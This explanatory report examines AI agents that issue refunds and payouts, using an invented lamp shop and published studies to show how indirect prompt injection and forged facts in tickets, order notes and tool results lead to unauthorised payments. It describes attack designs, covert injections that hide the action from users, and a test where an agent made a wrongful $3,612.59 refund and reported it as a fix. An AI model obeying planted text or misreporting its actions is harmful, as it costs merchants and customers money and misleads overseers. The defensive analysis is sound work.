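# Human approval for refunds and other billing actions that a language model starts from retrieved text

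## How a language model comes to issue a refund

In an ordinary online shop, an employee used to read the customer's complaint, look up the order and issue the refund. Many companies now give that work to an agent, which is a language model that reads information and calls tools in a loop until it finishes a task. Some of those tools only look up information, but others move money, so a customer's words can trigger a payment that no employee has considered.

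Salesforce's *State of Service*, a survey of 3,075 customer service workers in March and April 2026, found that 66 percent of service organisations reported using AI agents, up from 39 percent a year earlier. Of the case work that involved AI, 40 percent was handled without a person. Salesforce sells these agents, and its survey does not separate agents that can pay customers from those that only answer questions, so the share of organisations whose agents can pay customers is unknown. New products suggest that this share is growing. PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026) reported on 1 December that Amazon's cloud business had added refund agents to Amazon Connect Customer, its product for service departments.

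### An invented shop

Suppose an online shop called Tarn Lamps sells one model of lamp for $50. Most orders are for a single lamp, though cafés and small hotels sometimes buy ten at once, for $500. Each day the shop ships 1,000 orders and gets about 100 refund requests. If it granted all of them at the usual $50, it would pay back about $5,000 a day. Its policy allows a full refund within 30 days of delivery when a lamp arrives broken, and the shop takes the customer's word without asking for a photograph.

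The merchant is Tarn Lamps, which pays the refund, and the customer is whoever bought the lamp. A payment company, such as Stripe, handled the original card payment and carries out the refund. The approver is the person entitled to allow or refuse a refund before it happens. At Tarn Lamps that would be the support manager, but at first the shop does not ask anyone to approve refunds.

The shop's agent has four tools. Three fetch text by searching tickets (the shop's file of customer messages), reading an order, and reading the refund policy. The fourth issues a refund, which spends money.

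### From the email to the money

On 8 March a customer, Nora Beck, writes that order 1042 arrived five days ago with a cracked shade and asks for her money back. The ticket system files her email and starts the agent, which means the shop's software combines its standing instructions, a description of the four tools and Nora's email into one request and sends it to the model. The text a model works from at a given moment is called its context, and Nora's email is now part of it.

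OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for programmers, describes a five-step loop between an application and a model. The application sends the model a request with a list of tools. The model sends back a tool call, a structured request that ordinary software can carry out. The application runs its own code using the details in the call, then sends the model the result. The model either gives a final answer or makes another call, which repeats the loop. One of the guide's examples of what a tool might do is issue refunds for a lost order.

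In Nora's case the model first asks for order 1042. The software fetches the record (one lamp, $50, delivered 3 March) and adds it to the context. A second call brings in the refund policy. All the text that an agent reads while working is retrieved content: tickets, emails, attachments, web pages, database fields, the results of earlier tool calls. Five days is well inside 30 and a cracked shade counts as broken, so the model produces a third call:

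```json
{
  "call_id": "call_3",
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "arguments": {
    "order_number": "1042",
    "amount": 5000,
    "currency": "usd",
    "reason": "requested_by_customer"
  }
}
```

The software uses the `call_id` to match the result to the call. The amount is in cents, so 5000 means $50. Stripe's *Create a refund* describes real requests that also use cents.

No money has moved yet. The model has written some text, and it is up to the shop's software to act on it.

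That software first checks that the call has the right format. OpenAI offers a strict mode that makes every call match the format the programmer declared, with the right fields and the right type of value in each. This will catch a missing order number, but it won't catch a wrong order number or an amount entered as 50000 instead of 5000, because those values still have the right type. The software then checks whether this agent may issue refunds at all, and whether order 1042 belongs to the customer who opened the ticket. Some of the agent's permissions are set by its key, the secret code that software uses to identify itself to a payment company. Stripe's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, a guide to connecting agents to Stripe through a common standard, tells merchants to give an autonomous agent a key with only the permissions it needs. Stripe also announced that from December 2026 this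 connection would stop accepting keys with full access to an account. A restricted key can prevent a refund agent from changing prices, for example, but not from issuing a refund that the customer doesn't deserve.

OpenAI's guide also advises programmers not to make the model fill in values the software already has. In its refund example, an earlier step has settled the order, so the tool `submit_refund()` takes no arguments and code supplies the order number. OpenAI presents this as a way to reduce the model's work, but it also helps with security, because no text in an email can alter a number that the model never writes.

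Nora's refund passes both checks. The software looks up the card charge for order 1042 and sends the payment company the charge's identifier and the amount. Stripe's *Refund and cancel payments* describes what happens next if that company is Stripe. Stripe takes the $50 from the shop's available balance and submits the refund to the bank that issued Nora's card, and she sees the credit about 5 to 10 business days later. Tarn Lamps does not get back the fee it paid on the original sale. The shop can cancel some card refunds for a short time, but only by hand in Stripe's web dashboard, so the agent's software cannot cancel a refund it issued by mistake.

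Stripe also sets two limits that hold whatever an email contains. Refunds on a charge cannot add up to more than the charge, and a request for more produces an error. The money can go only to the payment method the customer used, so a stranger cannot have Nora's $50 sent to his own card. Neither limit depends on whether the shop owed the refund, so a café that bought ten lamps and received them intact could still end up with the lamps and the $500. The second limit is weaker for some payment methods, including bank transfers, because Stripe has to email the customer for account details. In some of these cases, the refund request has a field for that email address. If an agent copied the address from a ticket, whoever wrote the ticket would have some influence over where the money went.

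Stripe reports success, the software passes the report to the model, and the model writes Nora a short reply, all without anyone at Tarn Lamps having read her email.

### One stream of text

This works as long as the model treats the shop's instructions as instructions and Nora's email as information about a lamp. But both reach the model in the same form, as tokens, which are short pieces of text. The model produces each new token from the ones before it. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes the operator's instructions, the user's messages, retrieved content and the model's own reasoning as a single continuous stream.

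Developers put role tags around each passage to show whether it comes from the operator, the user or a tool. Models are supposed to rank the operator's words highest and to use a tool's output without obeying it. But the tags are tokens in the same stream as the text they label. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026), a paper on detecting malicious instructions, notes that the same layers of the network process trusted and untrusted text, with no hard boundary between the two.

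Ye and colleagues measured how much the tags matter. They trained a simple classifier on a model's internal activity to recognise which role the model was assigning to each token, using identical text under different tags so that the classifier could learn only from the tags. Then they tagged an entire conversation about gardening as user text. The classifier still scored the passages that sounded like the model's own reasoning at 85 percent for reasoning and 2 percent for user text. That case study used one small open model, but the paper finds the same pattern in others. The style of an email, which its writer controls, can therefore outweigh the tag on it.

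The tags may help even less at a shop than this suggests, because a customer in a live chat often writes in the user's role, and the model is meant to carry out the user's requests.

Older software had a similar problem and largely solved it. For years, attackers typed commands in SQL, the language programs use to control databases, into web forms and got databases to run them. Parameterised queries prevent this by keeping the command separate from the visitor's input, so the database never runs the input as a command. In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models may never have a similar fix, because they have no internal distinction between instructions and data and only predict the next token. He advises planning for the risk to remain.

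### Injection, source and sink

Indirect prompt injection means placing text in retrieved content to make an agent do something its operator or user did not ask for. David C's example is a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve the candidate for interview. The applicant can do this without access to the recruiter's system. At Tarn Lamps, someone could put such a line in an email or in the delivery notes box on the order form, and write it to look like a message from management about refunds.

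A lie is different from a prompt injection. If a customer reports a crack in an undamaged lamp, the agent that refunds her has followed the policy on false information, as a clerk might have. In practice the two overlap. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people through plausible stories, more than blunt commands. A model can also ignore an injection in a ticket, so *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* counts the presence of an injection and the success of an attack separately.

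OpenAI's article analyses such attacks using two terms from ordinary software security. A source is a place where an outsider can influence the agent, and a sink is an action that does harm when an outsider has influenced the agent. An attacker needs both. Tarn Lamps has sources wherever customers can write, and its obvious sink is `issue_refund`. The shop cannot close the sources, because its support agent has to read customers' messages, so most of the protections it can add are at the sink.

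The article makes the same point with a human support worker who can give out refunds and gift cards. The employer expects customers to mislead this worker sometimes, so it uses other systems to cap what the worker can give away. David C reports a stricter rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes a party's text, its privileges should drop to that party's. Nora is not allowed to issue herself a refund, so under this rule a model that has just read her email is not allowed to issue one either, and the shop's agent as described should not exist.

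### Automatic execution and the approval gate

Nora's refund was an example of automatic execution, in which software carries out a tool call as soon as the model produces it, without a person's approval. The alternative is an approval gate, software that holds a tool call until an authorised person approves or denies it. With a gate, the model would write the same call for order 1042, but the call would wait for the support manager, and the authority to pay would come from her rather than from the email.

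Merchants can mix the two. Fin, a support agent that works with Intercom's help desk software, offers a refund procedure much like the one at Tarn Lamps. It fetches the order, uses ordinary code to check the return window, and asks the customer to describe or photograph the damage. Fin issues the refund itself if the amount is below a threshold that the merchant sets, $100 in the vendor's example. Above the threshold, it collects the details and passes the case to an employee. Fin hands over the whole conversation instead of holding one finished tool call for approval, but in both arrangements a person reviews the case before the money is sent. Fin costs $0.99 for each conversation it resolves from start to finish, which partly explains why a merchant would want people to see as few cases as possible.

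In a survey of 3,566 customers by the research firm Gartner (2026), 87 percent called it essential that companies using generative AI for service provide a way to reach a person. That option lets customers leave a conversation with a machine, but it doesn't require anyone to approve a refund before the agent issues it. A customer who has just received $500 she was not owed is also unlikely to ask to speak to a person.

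### Other billing actions

Refunds are one of several actions that a merchant might let an agent take. Some of these actions send money out of the business, while others only change what a customer will owe. The first three descriptions follow Stripe's *Customer invoice balance*, and the one for store credit is based on Stripe's credit against future invoices.

- A refund returns all or part of a payment that the customer has made.
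- Store credit lowers what the customer pays next time and sends no money out.
- A credit note corrects an invoice the merchant has already issued, and on a paid invoice it can lead to a refund or to credit.
- A subscription cancellation ends a recurring charge, and with it the merchant's future income from that customer.
- A payout sends the merchant's money to a recipient, who need not have bought anything.

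Of these actions, a payout has the least built-in protection, because no original charge caps the amount or fixes the destination. Stripe's guide for agents marks refunds and sending money to a recipient as actions that need human confirmation. It does not mark cancelling a subscription this way.

### When the agent works for the buyer

A personal agent acts for the customer rather than the shop. PYMNTS's *Grok Bot Calls Customer Service, but Humans Remain on the Hook* (2026) describes one that telephones businesses and negotiates bills for paying subscribers, who are legally responsible for the calls. For such an agent, the merchant is one of the outsiders, and the merchant's emails and web pages are sources of retrieved text. The approver is the user, whose own money is at stake.

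Suppose Nora had let such an agent handle her refund request for the cracked lamp, and Tarn Lamps had offered $60 of store credit instead of the $50 refund. Only Nora can decide whether to take the credit, and only the support manager can approve paying out the $50.

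## How retrieved text leads to a refund nobody authorised

An outsider can get an undeserved refund from Tarn Lamps' agent by planting text that either tells the agent to pay or makes paying look correct. In both cases the model writes an ordinary `issue_refund` call, and the shop's software treats it just as it treated Nora Beck's.

Suppose a café owner bought ten lamps for $500 as order 1077, and all ten arrived intact 45 days ago. The shop's policy covers only broken lamps, and only for 30 days, so the shop owes him nothing.

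### A command in the delivery notes

When the customer placed the order, he typed a line in the delivery notes box that read like a standing instruction from the shop's management to refund the order in full. The line has no effect for six weeks because the agent has no reason to open the order. Then he emails the shop for a copy of his invoice, which gives the agent a reason to open it.

The ticket system starts the agent, which fetches order 1077 to find the invoice. The order record includes the delivery notes, so they enter the model's context along with the shop's real instructions. The model will ignore the line in the notes and send the invoice if it treats the line as customer text, but if it treats the line as an instruction, it will produce a refund call for 50000 cents and probably send the invoice too.

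The email that started this was harmless, so the shop would have found nothing by screening incoming email for suspicious wording. The wording had been in the order record since the sale.

### A false fact about the same order

Suppose the owner plants no instruction. He writes that the lamps arrived cracked, which the shop takes on trust, and attaches a document that looks like a courier's record of a replacement delivery last week. The agent reads the policy, takes the delivery date from the attachment, and works out that the shop owes the owner $500.

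If the support manager later read the agent's explanation, she would find a sensible reason for the refund, supported by a date and a document.

The claim about the cracks is a lie. The attachment also imitates a courier's record, so the agent may give it the weight that a real record from someone other than the customer deserves.

### Why the checks pass

The software checks the same few things in both cases. The call has an order number and a whole number of cents, so the format is right. The agent's key allows refunds. Order 1077 belongs to the person who opened the ticket. The $500 is within Stripe's limit, which is the original charge, and the money goes back to the card that paid.

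All of these checks examine only the call, not how the model came to write it. A café that really had received ten broken lamps would get its money through an identical call. Having code fill in the order number, as OpenAI's guide for programmers recommends, doesn't help either, because the attacker wants a refund on the order whose number the code would supply.

The checks do limit who can profit. The owner can seek refunds only on his own orders, and he must have paid the shop for something first.

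Commands and false facts need different defences. A support agent never needs to follow commands in a delivery note, so developers can train models to ignore them. But it has to accept some facts from customers, such as the crack in Nora's lamp, which wasn't in any database until she reported it.

### The third refund

In *Blocking at the Boundary*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) describe a test that produced a refund based on a false fact. They had an agent reconcile a business's refunds with the orders, payments and returns on file. On a first run, with nothing planted, the agent issued two refunds that the business owed and flagged another order as already refunded.

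The researchers then had the agent repeat the job with one change. When it issued the first proper refund, the tool's reply ended with an extra passage formatted as a summary of refund records. The passage included the false claim that the payment processor had returned the earlier refund for the flagged order, so the customer had never received it.

Before paying, the agent checked the order, the amount and the payee against the business's genuine records, and all three matched. It then accepted the false statement and issued a third refund, of $3,612.59. It completed the rest of the work, and its final report listed this payment as a problem it had fixed.

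The agent's check failed because it covered only the order, amount and payee, which were all correct. The false claim was about whether the earlier refund had arrived, and the check could not detect that.

Liu and colleagues distinguish two uses of the planted passage. Copying the refund amount from it is "value use", which the job may well require. Treating its statement about the missing money as grounds for another refund is "decision steering". Because one passage served both purposes, a rule about which text the agent may read would not separate them. The paper proposes an auditor that automatically checks each pending action for decision steering.

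The researchers used simulated tools, so no real money moved. A real payment company might have rejected this refund. For instance, if the earlier refund had covered the whole charge, Stripe's cap would have blocked another. The cap would not help if the earlier refund left room for a second, or if the business paid by another route, such as a bank transfer.

The researchers also planted the text in the refund tool's reply, where customers cannot normally write. They assume that an attacker can sometimes do this, for example by altering a record that a trusted tool later returns. A customer could more easily put the same claim in a ticket, but the agent would have more reason to doubt it there.

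### How the researchers made 479 attacks

The $3,612.59 refund came from one of the paper's 479 attacked runs. All of these runs used staged injections, in which the planted text takes effect over several connected steps while the agent continues its normal task.

Liu and colleagues recorded two commercial agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, each completing 320 ordinary tasks with nothing planted. The tasks covered eight kinds of work, including order handling, email, code review and financial analysis.

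For each attack, a separate model studied the recording of one task and planned what text to plant, where to plant it and what harm it should cause. A check rejected plans that an outsider clearly could not carry out. The system then planted the text in a fresh copy of the working files and had the agent repeat the task, with the plan and text fixed throughout the run. A judging model decided whether the intended harm had happened and whether the planted text had caused it. If an attack failed, the system diagnosed the failure and designed a new one, with at most three attempts on Claude Code and two on Codex.

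| Stage | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---:|---:|
| Combinations of task, goal and entry point tried | 837 | 1,016 |
| At least one successful attack | 505 | 765 |
| Attack also took several steps and left the main task running | 502 | 757 |
| Selected for review, at most one per task | 256 | 256 |
| Kept after human review | 240 | 239 |

Liu and colleagues warn against reading their result, 505 out of 837, as a 60 percent success rate for attacks on Claude Code. A combination of goal and entry point counted as a success if any attempt worked, and the number of attempts varied. The system was also more likely to pick combinations it had used least, so the mix was nothing like what a real company would face. The model that designed each attack also had a full recording of the agent doing the same task. Someone attacking Tarn Lamps could learn something by buying a lamp and asking for a refund,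 but he would not see the agent's tool calls.

The 479 runs cannot be used to calculate a success rate, because the researchers kept only the successful ones. They do show that such attacks are possible across many kinds of work. The system found at least one attack that worked for each of the 320 tasks on each agent. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, and the makers of both models have released stronger ones since.

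In 387 of the 479 runs, the agent still completed its original task intact. In the other 92, it kept to the task but altered or cut short the result. These figures partly reflect selection, since the researchers discarded runs in which the agent abandoned its task. Still, a manager who judged the agent by whether its reports arrived complete would have missed most of these attacks. Only 62 attacks took the minimum of two steps, while 237 took three and 180 took four or more, so the harmful action often came well after the agent had read the planted text.

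### Planning for deception that works

People have also long used the claim that a refund never arrived to trick human staff. OpenAI's March 2026 article on prompt injection gives the example of a customer who tells a support worker that a refund never went through, or threatens harm unless the worker pays.

According to the article, early injections could be as simple as an instruction added to a Wikipedia page, and models not trained to resist such text often obeyed it. As models became better at ignoring bare instructions, attackers began to surround their requests with plausible context. OpenAI describes a 2025 attack on ChatGPT written as a routine office email about a restructuring. In testing, it worked half the time when the user had asked for thorough research across the day's emails.

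A common defence is a filter that sorts incoming text into malicious and ordinary before the agent reads it. OpenAI reports that such filters do not usually catch fully developed attacks, because they have to detect a lie, often without the necessary context. At Tarn Lamps, a filter would receive a dated courier's record, and nothing in the wording would show that the courier never came.

OpenAI aims to limit the damage an attack can do, as an employer does with a support worker. To protect private information in ChatGPT, if the model is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation, the software either shows the user what would be sent and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transmission and tells the agent to find another way. This protection doesn't depend on anyone recognising the attack. Requiring human approval for refunds follows the same principle, although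 a manager may still approve a refund because they believe the false story behind it.

There is reason to put tighter limits on an agent than on a clerk. Text that fools a model may work wherever a company has deployed that model, whereas a customer who fools one clerk has to start again with the next. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1, from September 2026, gives the example of one email sent to a thousand inboxes, which could compromise every agent that summarises it.

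OpenAI expects a maximally intelligent model to resist social engineering better than a person could, which would weaken the case for limits outside the model. But the company also says such a model will not always be feasible or cost-effective to use, and a shop that wants cheap answers to routine tickets may well choose a less resistant model.

### A two-cent transfer at a bank

The harm also depends on which tools the deceived agent has. The digital bank bunq has an in-app assistant that answers customers' questions about their accounts. In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) describe a test of this assistant by their security company, Blue41.

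In the test, the attacker sends a customer €0.02 and writes an injection in the transfer's description. The customer later asks the assistant to show her recent transactions, and the assistant loads the description into the model's context along with the rest. Its reply includes a fake request, presented as coming from the bank, to confirm her identity again. The request appears inside the bank's own app and can mention her real transactions, so she has good reason to trust it.

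The bank, bunq, already had filters. In Blue41's illustration, a filter catches a crude injection with high confidence, but a more careful injection is hard to distinguish from ordinary transaction data. bunq has since changed the system, and Vissers and Van hamme report that this fixed the flaw.

This attack produced a phishing message, meant to trick someone into giving away information such as login details. It did not produce a payment, and it would have failed if the customer had ignored the message.

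A payment tool would have removed that last obstacle. The injected text could have led the model to write a payment call, which would have passed the bank's permission check because the logged-in customer was entitled to pay from her own account. The money could have left while she was looking at a list of transactions. The attacker would have needed to deceive only the model, unless the bank held the payment and asked her first. Such a payment, like a merchant's payout, lacks a refund's built-in limits, so the attacker could have named his own account as the destination.

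Personal agents pose the same risk. Suppose Nora's agent can read her email and pay her bills. A stranger posing as Tarn Lamps could email her and falsely claim that her payment for the lamp had failed, and the agent might send him $50 for a lamp she had already paid for. As in the $3,612.59 case, the agent would be correcting a payment problem that did not exist.

### A flight without a payment

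In *From Recon to Free Flights* (2026), Guy Amit, a researcher at the security company Akamai, describes an attack by a merchant's own customer. The target is Varda, a fictional travel agent that can search for flights, take payments and issue bookings. Varda's instructions allow a booking only after a successful payment.

The attacker typed text into the chat that resembled a payment record. The model treated it as real and called the booking tool. The tool required a transaction number but did not look it up in the payment database, so it accepted an invented one and booked a $602.24 flight that nobody had paid for. Amit notes that the text could also have come from a web page that Varda read while planning a trip.

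The model's mistake fits what Ye and colleagues found, that models identify the source of a passage partly by its style. The booking software had a simpler flaw, because its design assumed that the model had already checked the payment. Amit advises having the flight system look up the transaction itself, so that a false record in the conversation would have no effect. Akamai sells protection against such attacks. Varda is fictional, so the example cannot show how many real travel companies have this flaw.

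Varda's instructions had a similar rule that allowed a refund only after a confirmed cancellation. If the refund tool also left that check to the model, a false cancellation record could release money in the same way.

Tarn Lamps can check some false claims against its records, but not others. Its software looks up the card charge for each order, so it would catch an invented payment. The records also include the true delivery date, so the software could compare that date with the 30-day limit and ignore the café owner's attachment. But the shop has no record of whether a lamp arrived cracked.

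### How often current models follow injected text

Some of the evidence on current models comes from a public contest in which Gray Swan, an AI security testing company, invited people to attack 13 leading models over three weeks. The 464 participants made more than 272,000 attempts, and 8,648 succeeded, or about 3 percent. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent carried out the harmful action and hid it from its user. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) published the results in March, with co-authors from several AI companies and from the British and American governments' AI testing bodies.

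Gray Swan later built a benchmark from attacks that had worked on several models. Anthropic reports results on 1,804 of these attacks in 37 scenarios. The harms in these scenarios include unintended financial transactions. The results are the chance that an attacker succeeds within a given number of attempts.

*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's own test results, which accompanied its safety update of 7 October, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99 percent of direct injections but only 97.13 percent of indirect ones. In August, TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) described the same pattern in an earlier model. The indirect figure matters more for a refund agent, at least for text in order records and attachments.

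A third test, PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, adds attacks to long office tasks, such as analysing a portfolio of bonds. The attackers try to steal data, install ransomware or tamper with systems. Attacks succeeded in 34.9 percent of test cases across the original 21 models. The test is undated, but it includes Claude Fable 5.2, which came out on 9 November 2026.

| Date | Model | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
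|---|---|---|---:|
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gray Swan benchmark, one attempt | 0.1% |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gray Swan benchmark, 15 attempts | 1.0% |
| September 2026 | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Gray Swan benchmark, 15 attempts | 9.2% |
| October 2026 | GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect injection test | 2.87% |
| November 2026 or later | Gemini 4 Carbon | PromptArmor | 2.4% |
| November 2026 or later | GPT-6 Astra | PromptArmor | 7.6% |
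| November 2026 or later | Claude Fable 5.2 | PromptArmor | 10.0% |
| November 2026 or later | Grok 4.7 | PromptArmor | 33.3% |

These figures cannot be combined into a single ranking. Claude Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 faced different attacks on different tasks, so the gap between their results does not mean that 5.2 is many times weaker. VentureBeat found similar differences among companies' own safety documents for models from the spring of 2026. Anthropic reported how attackers' success rate grew with repeated attempts, OpenAI gave a single score, and Google published no injection test for Gemini 3. The testers also have different interests. Anthropic was reporting on its own product, while PromptArmor sells security services and presents its high success rates as a strength of its benchmark.

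The most relevant part of Anthropic's result for a refund agent is probably the scenarios in which the model uses tools. In those scenarios, Fable 5.1's rate was 0.0 percent even after 15 attempts. Gemini 3.7 Flash had the best overall result of any model from another company, and most of the others fell between 24 and 53 percent after 15 attempts, so a shop's choice of model can make a very large difference.

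Attacks that adapt to their target succeed much more often than a fixed set of attacks. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 with an automated attacker that had trained on the 40 coding scenarios used in the test and had 200 attempts at each. It succeeded in 56.87 percent of attempts, and at least once in 38 of the 40 scenarios. Adding a safeguard that inspects tool results cut the success rate to 12.80 percent, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 scenarios.

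Without that safeguard, every successful attack came from a request that Anthropic's safety software had passed to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. The software passed on requests much less often in the tool-use tests, so a refund agent might have this problem less often.

Anthropic considers the coding test unusually favourable to the attacker. A real attacker doesn't usually know the details of the system, and repeated attempts make him more likely to be noticed. The second protection is weak at Tarn Lamps because failed attempts would appear as polite refusals in tickets that nobody reads.

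Repeated attempts can succeed even when each one is unlikely to work. If every attempt has the same chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. At GPT-6 Sol's 2.87 percent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after 24 attempts. At 0.1 percent, it would take about 700. Real attempts are not independent. Text that fails once against a model will often fail again, so an attacker would have to vary the approach.

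These rates are also weak evidence about the café owner's second method. Anthropic measures how often an attacker can get a model to follow an injected instruction, and a false delivery date is not an instruction. A model could ignore every instruction injected into a ticket and still refund order 1077 because it accepted the forged courier record.

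## What automatic execution can cost

Tarn Lamps could survive losing $500 to the café owner. The bigger risk is that its agent keeps making the same mistake on later tickets, because no person reviews them before the agent sends the money.

A support worker who saw three cafés each report ten cracked lamps in one morning would probably ask a colleague what was going on. The shop's agent starts each ticket with a fresh context, so it has no information about the other cafés unless it happens to search for them. If it misreads the refund policy once, it will probably misread it on every similar ticket, including those that arrive at night.

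### The arithmetic

The most a merchant can lose before it stops the agent is a simple product:

*maximum loss = amount per action × actions per hour × hours until someone notices*

If the agent issues 10 undeserved refunds of $50 an hour and nobody notices for a day, Tarn Lamps loses $50 × 10 × 24 = $12,000.

Losing that much would take refunds on 240 separate orders, because Stripe won't refund more than the original charge and the shop's software checks that each order belongs to the person who opened the ticket. One attacker is unlikely to have placed 240 orders, but the shop ships 1,000 a day, so a quarter of one day's customers could cause the loss by copying a message posted on a bargain-hunting forum. Without an attacker, granting every refund request would cost less, about $5,000 a day, some of which the shop would owe anyway.

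The refund rate also affects how long an attack goes unnoticed. An extra $12,000 would more than triple the shop's usual refunds, and a manager who checks the total each morning would notice it. One undeserved refund an hour adds only $1,200 a day, which she might attribute to a bad batch of lamps. Over 30 days, the shop would lose $36,000, three times as much as in the fast attack.

The shop's balance at the payment company does little to limit losses, because a shop that takes at least $50,000 a day will rarely run out of funds. If it did, Stripe would hold further card refunds as pending until new sales covered them, which would only delay the loss. A single payout can be much larger than a refund.

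### Whether anyone notices

How long a loss goes on depends partly on what the agent reports afterwards. Researchers usually count an injection as successful once the agent has carried out the planted instruction. *Will the User Ever Know?* (Lee, Kim and Lee, August 2026) divides these successes into overt ones, where the agent's final reply reveals the unwanted action, and covert ones, where the reply leaves it out. An attack is covert if, for example, a user asks for her total spending in March, text hidden in a transaction makes the agent change her password as well, and the agent replies with only the total.

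The study used AgentDojo, a public collection of simulated tasks for agents with tools. It paired users' tasks with attackers' goals in 949 combinations, 144 of them in banking. Another model, GPT-4o, judged whether each reply revealed the attack, and the study compared a sample of these judgments with human ones.

Researchers examined 2,087 successful runs of existing attacks to see why some replies revealed the attack. The main difference was what the agent did last. In 71 percent of the runs where the reply revealed the attack, the agent had stopped straight after the attacker's action, and its reply described that action. In 68 percent of the runs where the reply did not reveal it, the agent had gone back to the user's task before replying, and its reply was about that task.

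Lee and colleagues then wrote an attack that exploits this pattern. The planted text is worded as a follow-up request from the user, with an instruction to return to the original task afterwards. They tested the attack with no defence and with five defences. The most relevant here is Task Shield, which checks whether each tool call serves the user's task before the call runs.

| Model | Succeeded, no defence | Succeeded and hidden, no defence | Succeeded, Task Shield | Succeeded and hidden, Task Shield |
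|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-235B | 55.43% | 36.04% | 11.17% | 10.75% |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 32.46% | 23.81% | 5.16% | 4.11% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 38.46% | 17.91% | 4.00% | 2.95% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 47.84% | 38.46% | 20.23% | 17.91% |

Task Shield stopped most of the attacks, but it stopped visible ones more reliably than hidden ones. Depending on the model, 47 to 80 percent of successful attacks were hidden without a defence, compared with 74 to 96 percent with Task Shield. A user who relied on the agent's replies would face far fewer successful attacks but would miss most of those that got through.

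An attack's success rate is a poor guide to how visible the attack is. On LLaMA-3.3-70B, an older attack called ChatInject succeeded in 32.14 percent of attempts, about as often as the new one, but only 2.63 percent of attempts both succeeded and stayed hidden. Adding the researchers' line about returning to the user's task raised that share to 26.34 percent.

These four models date from 2024 and 2025, and the best current ones resist injections far better, so the rates in the table don't show what an attacker would achieve today. The explanation for why replies don't mention the injected action may well still hold, since it depends on the order of the agent's steps. The study also covered only single requests, and in a longer conversation a user might find out later.

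The user of a personal agent reads its reply, as in the study. Nora might ask her agent when her replacement lamp will arrive and get the right date without learning that the agent had also paid a stranger $50.

At Tarn Lamps, the agent's reply goes to the customer. If the agent tells the café owner that his $500 is on the way, the attack is overt by Lee and colleagues' definition, but only the café owner learns of it. Even a report addressed to the merchant may not help. In Liu and colleagues' test, the agent openly reported its wrongful payment of $3,612.59 but listed it as a problem it had fixed. The shop would do better to count refunds in its payment company's records, and Nora would do better to rely on alerts from her bank.

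### Getting the money back

Once someone notices the mistake, the remaining loss depends on which action the agent took. The table follows Stripe's rules except where it names another company.

| Action | Who gains | How fast the money leaves | Whether the merchant can take it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund to the original card | The buyer | The buyer sees it after about 5 to 10 business days | Sometimes, for a very short time and only by hand |
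| Refund to a new destination | Whoever holds the new card or account | At Adyen, up to 40 business days | If Stripe has to ask for bank details, until the recipient supplies them |
| Store credit | The customer | No money leaves; a later invoice is lower | Yes, until an invoice uses it |
| Credit note | The customer | No money leaves unless the merchant adds a refund | Only while the invoice is open |
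| Payout | Anyone the merchant names | Almost instantly to a card; sometimes several business days to a bank account | Before it goes through; afterwards, only some US payouts |

A card refund takes days to reach the buyer, but Stripe's *Canceling a refund* describes the window for cancelling it as very short. Cancelling 240 refunds by hand would be slow. After the window closes, Stripe advises creating a new charge for the same amount, for example by sending the customer a payment link. Nora would probably pay if the shop had refunded her twice by accident, but the café owner would not.

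Refunds to a new destination remove the protection that stopped a stranger from collecting Nora's $50. Payment companies call them unreferenced refunds because the request doesn't refer to an earlier payment. In Adyen's *Refund* (2023), a guide from another payment company, the request instead contains the details of the card or bank account that should receive the money. Adyen makes merchants apply for permission first. Oracle's *Unreferenced Refunds* strongly recommends against enabling them because Oracle's system does not check whether such a refund relates to a real purchase. A merchant that gave an agent this tool would in effect be letting it make payouts.

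Store credit is much easier to undo. Stripe lets the merchant cancel a credit with an opposite entry, and a short program could do this for 240 mistaken credits. However, Stripe automatically applies the credit to the customer's next invoice in the same currency, and an opposite entry made after that doesn't remove it from the invoice. If the invoice is eligible to be voided, the merchant can void it to return the credit to the customer's balance, then reverse the credit there.

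According to Stripe's *Issue credit notes*, a merchant can void a credit note only if the invoice is open, so a mistaken note on a paid invoice is harder to correct.

Payouts are the hardest to recover. The merchant can cancel one while it is still processing, if Stripe marks it as cancellable. Once it has gone through, according to Stripe's *Manage payouts*, a merchant can request the return of a domestic US payout within 24 hours of creating it, but success is not guaranteed. Stripe offers no such reversal for domestic UK or cross-border payouts. A merchant that took a full day to notice the error would therefore miss the deadline for the earliest payouts, even in the US. According to Checkout.com's *Cancel a pending card payout*, a card payout cannot be reversed once its status is "Paid", because card networks require the money to reach the recipient almost instantly.

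### Paying twice

An agent can also issue a correct refund twice. Suppose a hotel orders ten lamps for $500 and one arrives broken, so the shop owes it $50. The shop's software sends the request and Stripe makes the refund, but the connection fails before the confirmation arrives. The software can't distinguish this from a request that never reached Stripe. If it sends the request again, Stripe may refund another $50, since the total refunded would still be below the $500 charge.

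Nora got her whole $50 back, so Stripe's cap on refunds would reject a repeat. Repeats are a risk with partial refunds, store credit and payouts.

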